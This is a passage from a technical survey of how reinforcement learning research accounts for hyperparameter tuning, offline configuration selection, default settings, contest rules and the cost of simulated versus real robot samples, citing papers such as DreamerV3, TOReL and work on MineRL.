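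| 1 | 65% | 12–88% |
| 5 | 71% | 30–88% |
| 13 | 76% | 50–88% |
| 35 | 80% | 62–88% |
| 100 | 83% | 63–88% |
| 200 | 84% | 67–88% |

After 35 episodes, the search was within four percentage points of its result after 200 episodes, so longer tuning added little on average. The intervals show how much the result depends on which configurations the bandit happens to pick.

Bae and colleagues conclude that one arbitrarily chosen configuration outperforms carefully tuned baselines, the best of which reached 53%. This holds on average, but the interval for one episode goes down to 12%, so an unlucky choice would do far worse than the baselines. The paper also gives no curves for the baselines, and the analysis covers only one dataset. The paper's main comparison uses BGP's best configuration for each dataset. On this dataset, BGP scores 90%, six points more than the simulated search reached after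 200 episodes.

Drawing such a curve takes far more interaction than the curve shows. Bae and colleagues trained and evaluated 960 policies, 16 for each of the 60 configurations, to simulate a search of 200 episodes.

### Lessons from 160,000 training runs

Much larger sweeps give a better idea of how many configurations a comparison needs. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (September 2026), Omi, Bae and colleagues trained 162,864 policies with ten algorithms on 114 datasets, using nearly a million GPU-hours. They ran about 200 trials for most pairs of algorithm and dataset, then checked how few trials would have given the same answer.

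On tasks with continuous actions, such as robot control, most of the improvement in the best score came within 25 to 50 trials, but the ranking of algorithms took longer to settle. A researcher could therefore find a strong configuration well before having enough evidence to say which algorithm was better. On Atari games, the ranking mostly settled within 10 to 25 trials, while the best scores kept rising.

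Omi and colleagues suggest 25 to 50 trials as a practical compromise. Jackson and colleagues' simulated searches use only eight policies, but their procedure has a different aim.

Tuning also changed how the algorithms ranked. On 49 datasets, BCQ was ahead of IQL when both used settings based on their original papers, but fell behind after tuning. Behavioural cloning often ranks near the bottom of published comparisons, but after tuning it ranked around the middle on continuous tasks, and a version that imitates only the better recordings came first on Atari. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov had found cloning competitive only when the budget was small, so its strong results here after about 200 trials are more surprising.

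The sweep also helps researchers decide whether to try more configurations or repeat one with more seeds. Omi and colleagues found that scores varied more between configurations than between seeds in 92% of the algorithm and dataset combinations they compared. Among the best quarter of configurations, the two kinds of variation were about equal. Extra seeds are therefore most useful after a search has found good configurations, and they can't make up for a search that missed them.

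Omi and colleagues scored each policy over 100 episodes, for a total of about 16 million episodes of interaction, even though the algorithms are meant to learn without interaction. This is harmless in simulators, and the published scores can save others from repeating the work, but nobody could tune a policy for a real factory this way.

### Tuning from recorded data alone

If interaction is impossible, the researcher has to use the recorded data to choose a configuration. *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Paine, Paduraru and colleagues, 2020) tested ways of doing this and confirmed that offline algorithms are sensitive to their hyperparameters. One option is fitted Q-evaluation, which uses this data to estimate how much reward a policy would earn. According to Omi and colleagues' summary of the study, these estimates often ranked policies well across 2,560 policies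 and ten tasks.

Engineers have started to use this approach. *From Observation to Intervention* (October 2026) trains a controller that holds buses at stops to keep them evenly spaced. It ranks configurations by the average value the agent's critic assigns at the end of training. Some configurations learned almost nothing useful from the records, so choosing one without ranking them would have been risky.

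In *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Fellows, Wibault and colleagues (2025) object that fitted Q-evaluation often overestimates rewards and has hyperparameters of its own, which researchers have tuned with online runs. They instead propose SOReL, which trains a policy and predicts its performance, and TOReL, which chooses hyperparameters for existing algorithms such as IQL and ReBRAC.

Both start by training several models of the environment on the recorded data. The models' settings are chosen to minimize a quantity called the posterior information loss:

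information loss = error of the models' average prediction + disagreement among the models

The error and the disagreement should also be about equal. If the error is much larger, the models are confidently wrong. With the models fixed, SOReL tries different settings for the policy, runs each resulting policy inside the models and keeps the one with the highest median reward. TOReL does much the same for other algorithms, but uses the predicted reward only to rank configurations.

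Fellows and colleagues prove that a small information loss limits how far a policy can fall short of the best possible one:

shortfall ≤ 2 · R · √(1 − exp(−loss / (1 − γ)))

R is the largest shortfall possible, γ is the discount factor, and the loss is the highest for any policy. The bound is rarely informative. With γ = 0.99, a common choice, the loss must be below about 0.003 for the bound to be smaller than R.

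The theorem applies only if the models are accurate wherever a policy might go, but a researcher can measure their error only on recorded situations. Fellows and colleagues accept that estimates are unreliable where data are scarce, and rely on disagreement among the models as a warning.

The experimental results are better than the bound suggests. SOReL's predictions missed the true reward by 120 points on HalfCheetah and 70 on Hopper, compared with 470 and 550 for fitted Q-evaluation. The HalfCheetah figure leaves out dataset sizes where SOReL's own check flagged a problem. Fellows and colleagues collected these datasets themselves to cover a wide range of behaviour, so the environment is easier to model from them than from a factory's routine records.

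TOReL's predictions had a strong and statistically significant correlation with true performance in 18 of 28 tuning tasks. In a smaller comparison of ten tasks, its predictions met this standard in six, and those of fitted Q-evaluation met it in four. Settings selected using TOReL performed at least as well on every dataset as those selected using four existing estimators, though each configuration was trained only once because of the cost.

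Fellows and colleagues also measured how much interaction TOReL saves. Tuning ReBRAC with Jackson and colleagues' bandit took this many steps to match it:

| Task | Online steps needed to match TOReL |
|---|---|
| Hammer | 5,000 |
| Pen | 7,700 |
| HalfCheetah | 16,000 |
| Hopper | 36,000 |
| Walker2d | Not matched within the budget |

The saving matters mainly where every test is slow or dangerous, because these step counts are small for a simulator. A HalfCheetah episode has 1,000 steps, so 16,000 steps are only 16 episodes, while a single online TD3 run in Franke and colleagues' experiments took a million steps.

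An engineer who can run some interaction steps can also choose how to divide them between comparing policies and training them further. *Adaptive Policy Selection and Fine-Tuning under Interaction Budgets for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes tuning samples and training samples from a single budget, so every step used to find the best starting policy is unavailable for improving it.

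### Where the search range came from

Like counts based on grid size, performance curves leave out the earlier runs that narrowed the search range. If such runs had ruled out the configurations scoring 20 and 40 in the example, a random search over the other three would have an expected score of 80 after one trial and 89 after two, instead of 60 and 76. The method would then beat the rival's 70 at every budget, although the algorithm is the same.

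Dodge and colleagues wrote in 2019 that it is often impossible to measure how much past experience has narrowed the search ranges for popular models, and that well-understood models may have an advantage as a result. So a comparison isn't fair just because both methods get the same number of trials.

Later protocols also don't reveal how many runs went into finding the hyperparameter ranges, even if they require the same range for every dataset, which stops authors from adjusting it for each task. Jackson and colleagues took their ranges from each algorithm's original paper, whose authors had often chosen them for some of the same tasks. Jackson and colleagues partly blame such overfitted hyperparameters for the poor results of the model-based algorithms outside locomotion.

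Tuning from recorded data doesn't avoid the problem either. TOReL also searched among combinations that Jackson and colleagues had already suggested. "Post-Hoc Critic Comparison" uses one configuration for each group of tasks and took its main settings from two earlier algorithms, without looking at evaluation scores. Its own tuning budget is therefore close to zero, but the inventors of those algorithms probably ran policies to find those settings.

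Omi and colleagues checked their ranges by testing whether the best tenth of trials lay unusually close to the edges. For most algorithms these trials didn't, which suggests that the ranges were wide enough to include good values. The check can't detect the opposite problem, a range that earlier researchers had already centred on the best values.

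## Methods that need no tuning on the test task

Researchers can avoid part of the problem with search ranges by testing each method on tasks it was not tuned for. If a method works on such tasks, someone with a new task needs only the samples for the final run.

### Complete algorithms

In *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), Jordan, Chandak and colleagues criticize the standard procedure of tuning an algorithm and then reporting fresh runs of the best configuration. Their extreme example is an algorithm that treats every weight of its policy as a hyperparameter. Tuning would find the best policy, so the final run would use almost no samples, even though all the learning happened during tuning. Ordinary tuning is a milder version of this, because a good learning rate or exploration setting also contains information about the task.

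An algorithm is complete on an environment if the only input it requires is basic facts about that environment, such as the number of possible actions. Most existing algorithms also require hyperparameters, but a designer can make any of them complete by specifying a probability distribution for each hyperparameter and drawing a new configuration for every run. The distribution then becomes part of the algorithm, and the algorithm's average score is the score a researcher can expect from a single trial, which is the first point on a best-of-n curve. The designer can also add a rule that adjusts settings during training, or even a whole tuner, as long as the tuning fits into the budget of a single run and no information carries over to the next run. SEARL, with its own settings fixed, would qualify as a complete algorithm if its 2 million interactions were counted as one run.

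Jordan and colleagues compared 11 complete algorithms on 15 small environments, with 10,000 runs of each algorithm on each environment. A run's score was its average reward over all of training, so slow learning lowered it. To put the environments on one scale, they calculated how often a run of one algorithm beat the runs of another. They weighted the environments as if an opponent had picked the ones that made each algorithm look worst, so that no algorithm could benefit from a favorable selection.

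Two algorithms using Parl2, a rule that sets the learning rate automatically, scored highest, at 0.46 and 0.44 out of 1. The next best scored 0.16, and PPO scored lowest, at 0.05. All 11 algorithms did nearly as well as possible with good settings. They differed mainly in how often a random configuration failed, which a comparison of tuned algorithms doesn't measure.

PPO's last place is weak evidence against it. Based on the 95% intervals, its rank could be anywhere from third to eleventh, and in environments with continuous observations, every algorithm used simple linear functions instead of the deep networks that PPO normally trains. The result also depends on the hyperparameter distributions that Jordan and colleagues chose. Drawing hyperparameters at random rules out tuning on the test task, but the distributions, like any search range, may be based on earlier tuning.

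### One configuration for every task

Drawing settings at random is a harsh test, because few users would ignore a default that is known to work. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*, ask instead whether an algorithm has one configuration that does well on a whole set of tasks. Their procedure has four steps:

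1. Run every configuration on every task with a few seeds.
2. Convert each score into the share of all runs on that task that scored lower.
3. Choose the configuration with the highest average over all tasks.
4. Run that configuration on every task again, with many more seeds.

They tried this with four algorithms on six small tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. Two of the algorithms train neural networks and had 48 configurations each. The other two use simpler, hand-designed features and had 72 each. To find the true ranking, they ran every configuration 250 times on every task, for a total of 360,000 runs and about 75 billion samples.

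They then simulated 10,000 papers by drawing much smaller sets of runs from this collection. In each simulated paper, they tuned every algorithm separately for each task and checked whether the four came out in the right order. This is how often the order was wrong:

| Task | 3 seeds | 10 seeds | 30 seeds | 100 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 47% | 31% | 22% | 1% |
| Cartpole | 7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
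| Cliff World | 54% | 19% | 14% | 0% |
| Lunar Lander | 16% | 7% | 1% | 0% |
| Mountain Car | 22% | 9% | 7% | 0% |
| Puddle World | 18% | 16% | 8% | 0% |

The procedure with one configuration for all tasks found the right overall ranking in every simulated paper, with only three seeds for tuning. The comparison is somewhat unequal, because one overall ranking is easier to get right than a ranking for each task, and each of these papers also used 250 seeds for the final evaluation. Patterson and colleagues acknowledge that conclusions about single tasks were less consistent. But for the overall ranking, the procedure was more reliable than separate tuning with ten seeds and took fewer runs in total, 10,320 compared with 14,400.

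In the main example, tuning separately for each task and using one configuration for all tasks ranked the algorithms in the same order, but made them look very different in dependability. With separate tuning, a variant of DQN called DeepQ seemed to work on every task. With one configuration, it did worse than random play on Cliff World and Lunar Lander, because the configuration that was best overall performed poorly on those two tasks. For some algorithms and simulated papers, switching from separate tuning to one configuration lowered the score by almost 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1.

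They also used the benchmark to examine an old disagreement about DDPG, an algorithm for continuous control that explores by adding random noise to its actions. Some researchers make the noise vary smoothly over time, and others draw it independently at each step. Across 28 simulated control tasks, with one configuration for each version, the choice made no meaningful difference.

This benchmark requires one configuration for all tasks, but that configuration is still chosen using the test tasks. The benchmark can therefore show that a good common configuration exists, but not that anyone could have picked it in advance. Patterson and colleagues also tested this by tuning on two randomly chosen tasks and evaluating on all six. The ranking became very unstable, even with 100 seeds per configuration, and settings chosen on other tasks were likely to make DQN worse than random play on Lunar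 Lander. Two tasks are not much to tune on, though. The traditional advice for Atari is to tune on five games and test on all 57.

### How much an algorithm depends on tuning

*A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, by Adkins, Bowling and White, turns the gap between separate and common tuning into a measure. It first rescales performance on each task so that 0 is the 5th percentile of all results and 1 is the 95th. If Γ(e, h) is the rescaled score of configuration h on task e, and there are N tasks, then

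sensitivity = (1/N) · Σₑ maxₕ Γ(e, h) − maxₕ (1/N) · Σₑ Γ(e, h)

The first term lets every task have its own best configuration, and the second allows only one for all tasks. Suppose an algorithm has three configurations and two tasks:

| Configuration | Task 1 | Task 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Y | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Z | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

With separate tuning, X is best for the first task and Y for the second, and the average is 0.95. The best single configuration is Z, which averages 0.70, so the sensitivity is 0.25.

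Adkins and colleagues tested PPO and six variants of it on five simulated robots. Each variant rescales one quantity that PPO uses, such as the observations or the advantages (estimates of how much better an action turned out than expected). They ran every combination of five values for each of four hyperparameters, with 200 seeds per combination. This took more than 4.3 million runs and 13 trillion steps, more steps than OpenAI Five's entire training.

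All three ways of rescaling advantages improved the score with separate tuning, but they also raised sensitivity. The score of the best common configuration is the separately tuned score minus sensitivity, so a user who won't tune benefits only if the tuned score rises more than sensitivity does. That happened with the usual method, which rescales within each small batch of data. The two methods based on percentiles raised sensitivity more than the tuned score, so the best common configuration got worse. Both come from work on DreamerV3, an agent whose designers wanted to make tuning less necessary. None of the six variants clearly improved the tuned score while reducing sensitivity.

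The measure needs to be read together with performance, because an algorithm that fails equally with every configuration has a sensitivity of zero. Researchers could also lower an algorithm's sensitivity by adding easy tasks on which nearly any configuration works. The measure also doesn't distinguish between an algorithm with one sensitive hyperparameter and an algorithm with dozens. To capture that difference, Adkins and colleagues count the fewest hyperparameters that someone has to tune for each task to reach 95% of the fully tuned score, while the rest keep values shared across tasks.

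They also counted the hyperparameters of well-known algorithms, leaving out those that describe the network's architecture:

| Type | Algorithm | Year | Hyperparameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns values of actions | Q-learning | 1989 | 3 |
| | DQN | 2013 | 16 |
| | Rainbow | 2017 | 25 |
| | Agent57 | 2020 | 34 |
| Learns a policy directly | Actor-critic | 1983 | 3 |
| | PPO | 2017 | 24 |
| Learns a model of the environment | Dyna | 1991 | 4 |
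| | DreamerV1 | 2020 | 26 |
| | DreamerV3 | 2023 | 41 |

Newer algorithms have more hyperparameters partly because they keep those of the algorithms they extend. Rainbow has all 16 of DQN's, four from a method that replays important experiences more often, and five of its own. But an algorithm with many hyperparameters may still need little tuning. DreamerV3 has the most in the table, and its main attraction is that it is supposed to work without users changing them.

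### Agents with one fixed configuration

Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, tested DreamerV3 on more than 150 tasks, from Atari games to simulated robots. Like SimPLe, DreamerV3 learns a model of its environment and practises inside it. Hafner and colleagues report that a single configuration did better than specialized algorithms on a wide range of benchmarks, although researchers had designed or tuned many of those algorithms for the benchmark they were compared on.

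Most of what makes this possible is careful rescaling. Rewards can be a thousand times larger in one game than in another, and settings that suit one scale usually fail on the other. DreamerV3 therefore predicts a compressed version of large quantities:

symlog(x) = sign(x) · ln(|x| + 1)

DreamerV3 uses symlog, which turns 10 into 2.4 and 1,000 into 6.9 but hardly changes values near zero. It also divides expected total rewards by their typical range, unless that range is below 1, so that one exploration setting can work for games with large or small rewards. Adkins and colleagues found that symlog made PPO worse when they applied it to the values PPO learns to predict, though they note that rewards on their five robots may not have varied enough in size for symlog to help.

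The strongest evidence for DreamerV3 comes from Minecraft, a game in which players dig and build in a randomly generated world. Training takes about nine days on one GPU, so Hafner and colleagues used the default settings instead of tuning extensively. All ten runs found a diamond within 100 million steps, which no earlier algorithm had managed from scratch without human data or a specially designed curriculum. DreamerV3's average score was 9.1, with one point for each of 12 milestones. Rainbow scored 6.3 and IMPALA, another established agent, scored 7.1, even though both had some tuning for Minecraft, an advantage that baselines usually lack. Hafner and colleagues did adapt the game itself, for example by simplifying the controls and making a jump last longer than one step so that it would work.

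DreamerV3's configuration isn't completely fixed across benchmarks. It replays each recorded step 32 times on average in Minecraft and in long Atari runs, 128 times on Atari 100k and 512 times on two sets of control tasks. The network has 12 million parameters on those control tasks and 200 million elsewhere. Hafner and colleagues chose the amount of replay to suit each benchmark's sample budget, and say the smaller network performs equally well on the control tasks. A user knows the budget before training starts, so a rule for setting replay based on it would still satisfy Jordan and colleagues' definition of a complete algorithm. But the rule has to be part of the method. Without one, a user with an unusual budget would have to guess how much replay to use.

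Some users tune DreamerV3 anyway. *Flying on Imagination* (2026) describes a similar agent for a small drone and begins with a search over four hyperparameters, including the size of the network and the length of the training sequences. The same kind of configuration worked best in all four test environments, so the developers could reuse it without further tuning. They judged configurations by how well the model predicted what would happen next, which is a less direct test than whether the drone reached its goal.

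### Contests that retrain submitted code

Even when a configuration is fixed, readers must trust that its designers didn't adjust it for the test. The organizers of the MineRL contests removed the need for trust by training the agents themselves to obtain a diamond in Minecraft. In *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Milani, Topin and colleagues (2020) describe how the finalists submitted learning programs instead of trained agents. The organizers started each program from random weights and gave it six days and 8 million frames (about 110 hours of play) in a version of the game with new textures and altered actions that the teams had never seen. They also deleted every file larger than 4 megabytes so that nobody could submit a trained network.

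No team found a diamond, though the best one got as far as the last item needed before it. The entries still worked with the new textures and actions. The three best scores averaged 48, compared with 44 in the first round, where teams had trained their own agents on the ordinary game. Some of the increase probably came from improvements between the rounds, since each finalist received $1,500 worth of computing for further experiments.

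According to *Towards robust and domain agnostic reinforcement learning competitions* (Guss, Milani and colleagues, 2021), under these rules teams had still divided the task into small, hand-designed parts that relied on knowing what each Minecraft action and item meant. For the 2020 contest, the organizers therefore passed the actions and inventory information through a randomly trained network that turned them into lists of 64 numbers. Participants could no longer write rules such as "craft a pickaxe when you have three planks", because none of the numbers was labelled as a pickaxe or a plank. The agent could still learn what the numbers did, and the organizers could change the encoding before retraining.

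These contests rule out pretrained weights, undisclosed computation in the final run and settings that work only on one version of the game. They don't limit how much teams practise on the ordinary version beforehand. In 2019, each finalist could also submit five programs and keep the best result, so a team could use up to 40 million frames of the hidden version, five times the official limit.

The limit also doesn't cover human data. Teams could learn from 60 million recorded frames of people playing, more than seven times the number an agent was allowed to collect. The team that came second in 2019 learned from these recordings alone, so its agent used no samples by the contest's count. DreamerV3 later found diamonds without human data, but it needed 100 million steps, over 12 times the contest's limit, and played under somewhat easier conditions.

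### Default settings contain earlier tuning

Developing default settings also uses samples. Hafner and colleagues write that they tried other ways of rescaling rewards but couldn't find settings for them that were stable across domains. That is a sensible way to design a general method, but it means they compared alternatives on many kinds of task before choosing the published configuration. The sample counts for the final runs exclude those comparisons. When the same benchmarks are then used for testing, even a single configuration can fit them unusually well.

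*The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) recommends that researchers say which environments they used for development and which for evaluation, ideally with no overlap, and compare algorithms only on the evaluation set. The test of BBF on 29 additional Atari games came close to this.

Omi and colleagues show how much good defaults can achieve on held-out tasks. For each of six offline algorithms, they took the best tenth of the configurations on every training environment, pooled them and used the median value of each numerical hyperparameter. The idea is that good values for different tasks overlap, so a value in the middle should be safer than the winner from any one task. They tested the resulting configurations on 25 environments that had played no part in choosing them:

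| Settings | Interquartile mean score (expert = 1) |
|---|---|
| Defaults of a standard software library | 0.47 |
| New defaults, no tuning on the test environment | 0.70 |
| Full tuning on the test environment | 0.93 |

The new defaults delivered half of the gain from full tuning without any trials on the test environment. They missed the other half, which suggests that a user who can't tune still loses a lot, even with defaults based on an unusually large search. Omi and colleagues say that the most important hyperparameters and their best values differ between environments, so no single configuration could recover all of the gain. They recommend their defaults as a starting point rather than a replacement for tuning.

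For one new user, the search behind these defaults would be an enormous development cost, but thousands of users could share it.

Held-out tasks also lose their value with use, because once researchers publish scores on a hidden task, others tend to keep the ideas that did well on it, even if nobody tunes hyperparameters there. The MineRL organizers gave the 2020 participants the code of the best 2019 entries. This helped newcomers, but it also let new entries build on a year of other people's experiments on the same game.

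### Counting what developers built in

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) proposes a measure that would charge for such advantages. Chollet argues that skill alone is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can produce almost any level of skill at a task by supplying enough built-in knowledge or training data. The proposal is to measure how efficiently a system turns what it started with and what it experienced into new skills. In simplified form, for one task:

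efficiency ≈ skill reached × difficulty of generalizing ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

In Chollet's measure, difficulty means how far a task goes beyond what the system's experience prepared it for. The measure averages over a chosen range of tasks. Ordinary sample efficiency divides by experience alone, while Chollet's measure adds to the denominator everything in the system before training, such as pretrained weights, hand-written rules and well-chosen settings.

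*On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) explains that Chollet quantifies these terms with algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in an object by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Built-in knowledge is then measured by how much it shortens the description of a solution to the task.

The amount of information in a piece of knowledge can differ greatly from the number of samples it took to acquire. In the invented example, method A's developers used 8.1 million samples to choose one of 81 configurations. For anyone who already has the list, that choice contains at most log₂ 81, or about 6.3, bits of information. By comparison, a file of network weights just under MineRL's limit of 4 megabytes could hold about 32 million bits. Under Chollet's measure, a search that used many samples to find a few settings would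 therefore count as a very small advantage. That is reasonable for judging how well a finished system learns, but a laboratory can't use the measure to estimate how many samples it will need to develop one.

The measure is also hard to calculate. No procedure can find the shortest program for every object, and compression software gives only an upper limit on its length. For a neural network, someone would have to estimate how much the initial system shortens the description of a solution, usually without knowing the shortest solution. The boundary of the system is also unclear. For example, the 84 × 84 grey images in Atari research reflect choices people made long ago, and they could count as part of the agent or part of the task.

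*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts Chollet's idea that intelligence is efficiency in acquiring skills, but accepts that such efficiency is one sign of intelligence. This dispute matters little for comparing learning algorithms. Chollet's idea can be useful even without a number for prior knowledge, because two systems that start with similar knowledge and have similar experience can be compared by the skill they reach. MineRL approximated this by giving every team the same recordings and the same limit on frames, and by hiding what the actions meant. The teams still differed in what they already knew about training agents for Minecraft.

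## Simulated samples, real samples and reuse

The counts so far give every sample the same weight, although some cost far more than others. A step in a simulator takes a little computation. A step on a robot takes time, usually with someone watching, and it wears out parts and may break them. Putting a price on each kind of sample turns a count into a cost:

total cost = c_sim · n_sim + c_real · n_real

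Here n_sim and n_real are the numbers of simulated and real steps, and c_sim and c_real are the prices per step.

### Pricing a robot's training

*The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-legged robot built from about $2,200 of parts. It learned to walk with soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm for continuous control. Each run lasted 80 minutes and took 40,000 steps, one every 0.12 seconds. Someone had to stay nearby to untangle the robot from its cables. At an assumed $90 an hour for supervision and wear, one run costs $120, or $0.003 per step.

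For simulated steps, Dorner cites a price of $25 for a billion frames of a simulated 3D environment. Assume that a step in the ant's simulator costs the same as one of those frames, and that a team tests 100 configurations on ten seeds each, for 3 million steps per run:

| | Steps | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning in simulation | 3 billion | $75 |
| One training run on the robot | 40,000 | $120 |

The three billion simulated tuning steps cost less than the single final run on the real robot. The whole project uses 75,000 times as many steps as its final run but costs only 1.6 times as much. The same tuning on the robot would cost $9 million and take more than 11 years. Simulated steps could easily be ten times as expensive, for example if the agent updates its network often, but the tuning would still cost only $750.

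Using a single price for all real steps is a simplification. Early steps are riskier because an untrained agent moves at random, and Lupu and colleagues shortened the random phase from 5,000 steps to 2,000 partly to protect the robot. They also found that the robot gradually wore holes in its feet and that dust from the wooden floor changed the friction. One broken leg took less than ten minutes to repair, but a similar accident with an industrial machine could cost more than all the training.

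Simulated steps should also not always be given little weight. Vandergrift and colleagues argue that total computation is a suitable measure when the goal is to solve the simulator itself, and sample efficiency is suitable when the simulator stands in for learning in the real world. The Atari 100k limit makes sense only in the second case, since emulator steps are very easy to generate. A researcher who limits the final run to 100,000 steps because real steps are hard to collect, but ignores millions of tuning steps because they are simulated, is treating the same kind of step in two different ways. This is consistent only if a user with a real machine could also do the tuning in simulation.

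### How the price affects the best design

Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, combine the cost of the environment with the cost of the model. A training run costs an amount proportional to

(N + N_e) · E

where N is the number of parameters in the model and E is the number of interactions. N_e is the cost of one step of the environment, expressed as the size of a model that would cost the same to run for one step.

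Larger models typically need fewer interactions to reach a given score. Suppose a model with 10,000 parameters needs 100 million interactions, and one with a million parameters needs 10 million:

| Cost of the environment (N_e) | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 trillion | 10 trillion |
| 100,000 | 11 trillion | 11 trillion |
| 1 million | 101 trillion | 20 trillion |

The small model needs a tenth as much total compute as the large one when the environment uses none, and the large model needs a fifth as much as the small one when the environment uses a lot. Ordinary sample efficiency corresponds to the case where N_e is so large that the model's own compute hardly matters. Hilton and colleagues conclude that, for training from scratch, a model that uses far less compute per step than its environment is usually a poor choice.

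But there is a limit to how many samples a larger model can save. In StarPilot, a simple shooting game, an infinitely wide network would still need about half as many interactions as the largest model in the study, according to an extrapolation of the results.

The formula (N + N_e) · E covers one run, and adding it up over all runs gives the total for a whole project. Tuning also affects the best trade-off. Hilton and colleagues write that their numerical results depend crucially on well-tuned hyperparameters, above all the learning rate.

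### Do settings carry over from simulation to reality?

Tuning in simulation, as Dorner suggests, would make most development samples easy to collect, but only if settings that work in the simulator also work on the real machine.

The results from the ant robot are mixed. For SARSA(λ), a simple algorithm without a neural network, Lupu and colleagues searched 100 configurations in simulation. With the best one, the robot learned to walk within about an hour in all five trials. For SAC, they started from the defaults of a software library. The robot learned poorly until they multiplied the rewards by a larger number, which had the same effect in simulation. A simulated search could therefore have found this setting, but they apparently discovered the problem on the robot.

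They also took ten policies trained in simulation and ran them on the robot without further training. All ten walked in the right direction, but the policy that did best in simulation ranked only sixth on the robot. Choosing the top policy from a simulated search could therefore mean missing several better ones.

*What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) found a more serious problem. Agents trained with SAC in simulation, then continued training on an arm, a four-legged robot and a race car. When the policy was updated as often as the critic and with the same learning rate, on all three robots training was unstable and performance failed to improve. A critic trained in simulation overrates some actions in the real world. The policy then shifts toward those actions and reaches situations where the critic is even less accurate.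 Updating the policy only once for every 20 critic updates, with a lower learning rate, made training stable.

An ordinary simulated search would probably have missed this instability, because it comes from the difference between the simulator and reality. But As and colleagues reproduced it without a robot by training an agent in one simulation and continuing in an altered one, for example with a more slippery floor. Tuning in simulation is likely to work better if it includes such a change.

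Even then, simulated scores can miss important differences between policies. As and colleagues trained one policy for the four-legged robot in 128 randomly varied copies of the simulator and another in 8,192. The two did about equally well in simulation, but the one trained in 128 copies was much less stable on the robot.

Other projects differ in how far they rely on transfer. *What, not how* (2020) used the same algorithm settings in simulation and on a real robot. *Mulligan* (2026) lists a learning rate three times as high and batches four times as large in simulation as on the robot. *Reinforcement Learning in Ultracold Atom Experiments* (2023) recommends tuning in simulation before a slow physics experiment, and an agent trained in a simple model of the apparatus behaved similarly on the real apparatus. *CURE* (2024) reports that the navigation software settings that used the least energy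 in simulation were no longer the best on the physical robot, where energy use rose by a factor of 2.57.

### Building a realistic simulator

A simulator has to resemble the real machine, and checking this takes real data. *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot* (2025) describes a typical procedure for a commercial four-legged robot. The developers trained a policy in simulation, ran it on the robot and recorded the result. They then adjusted eight simulator parameters, such as joint friction, until simulated movements matched the recording. They trained a new policy in the adjusted simulator and did not need to repeat the process.

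*Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning for Vision-Based Dexterous Manipulation on Humanoids* (2025) uses a similar method. The robot performs a set of joint movements, and a program compares them with many randomly generated versions of the simulator and picks the closest match. The robot has to perform the movements only once, however many versions the program tries.

Lupu and colleagues measured the stiffness of the ant's joints with a kitchen scale and the friction of the floor with a tilted plate. These measurements didn't eliminate every error in the simulator. In early experiments, simulated agents moved forward by rapidly shaking their feet. This didn't work on the robot, so the developers had to change how the simulator handled contact with the ground.

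In these cases, calibration probably took few real samples compared with training. Calibration would be harder for a chemical plant that can't safely run outside its normal range, because there would be no records of what happens there.

Simulated samples can also support real ones during the final run, but their value is limited. Liu, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Fidelity Policy Gradients Stabilize Data-Scarce Reinforcement Learning*, pair each real episode with simulated movements that start from the same positions. They use the simulated results to cancel some of the noise in the real ones. At best, this reduces the variance to

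(1 − ρ²) × the original variance

where ρ is the correlation between the paired results. On a real arm, they measured a correlation of about 0.6 for whole episodes, which leaves 64% of the variance. Four real episodes are then worth about six, and no amount of extra simulated data can raise this further unless the simulator becomes more accurate.

### Training times on real robots

Several papers from 2026 report that robots learned a task in about an hour or less. Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues (2026), in *Res-HIL*, and Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReF-HIL*, trained robot arms while a person watched and took over when the agent was about to fail. They disclose much less about how they developed their methods than about the final runs:

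| Paper | Training time on the robot | Where the settings came from | Real runs disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lupu and colleagues | About an hour | Simulated search for SARSA(λ), adjusted library defaults for SAC | 15 trials of 80 minutes; earlier experiments mentioned but not counted |
| As and colleagues | About 10 minutes for the arm, after training in simulation | Partly simulated searches; other values in the released code | More than 100 |
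| Iavorskaia and colleagues | 20 to 45 minutes | Mostly unexplained; one set for all five tasks | Three repeats of each experiment; no earlier runs |
| Luo and colleagues | 18 to 63 minutes to reach 90% success | Listed in a supplementary video | No earlier runs |

The figure of more than 100 runs from As and colleagues is the most informative, but many of those runs tested their recipe with one part removed, so we can't tell from it how many runs they needed to find the recipe.

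The published experiments alone can take far longer than the headline training time. Res-HIL reached 100% success on its easiest task within ten minutes. But Iavorskaia and colleagues compared four online methods on five tasks, with three repeats each, which would have taken 40 hours if every run used its full time budget. The training times also leave out the 20 demonstrations that a person gave beforehand. At the pace the paper reports, those would have taken about six minutes on the easiest task, where training took eight minutes.

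Baselines are also harder to tune properly when real samples are expensive. HIL-SERL, an established method, reached 94% and 100% success on two peg-insertion tasks in experiments by Iavorskaia and colleagues, but at most 17% on each of five tasks in experiments by Luo and colleagues. The tasks and training times differed, so the gap doesn't prove that anyone set the method up badly. But Luo and colleagues say only that they adapted the public code to their robot, so readers can't tell how much of the gap comes from tuning.

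Human help should be counted separately from robot time. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reports that a new method, PACT, cut average training time over five real tasks from 80.7 to 63.0 minutes. The share of steps under human control also fell, from 47.1% to 32.3%. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 38 minutes of human control before and 20 after. PACT therefore reduced robot time by about a fifth and human control time by nearly half.

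### When development pays for itself

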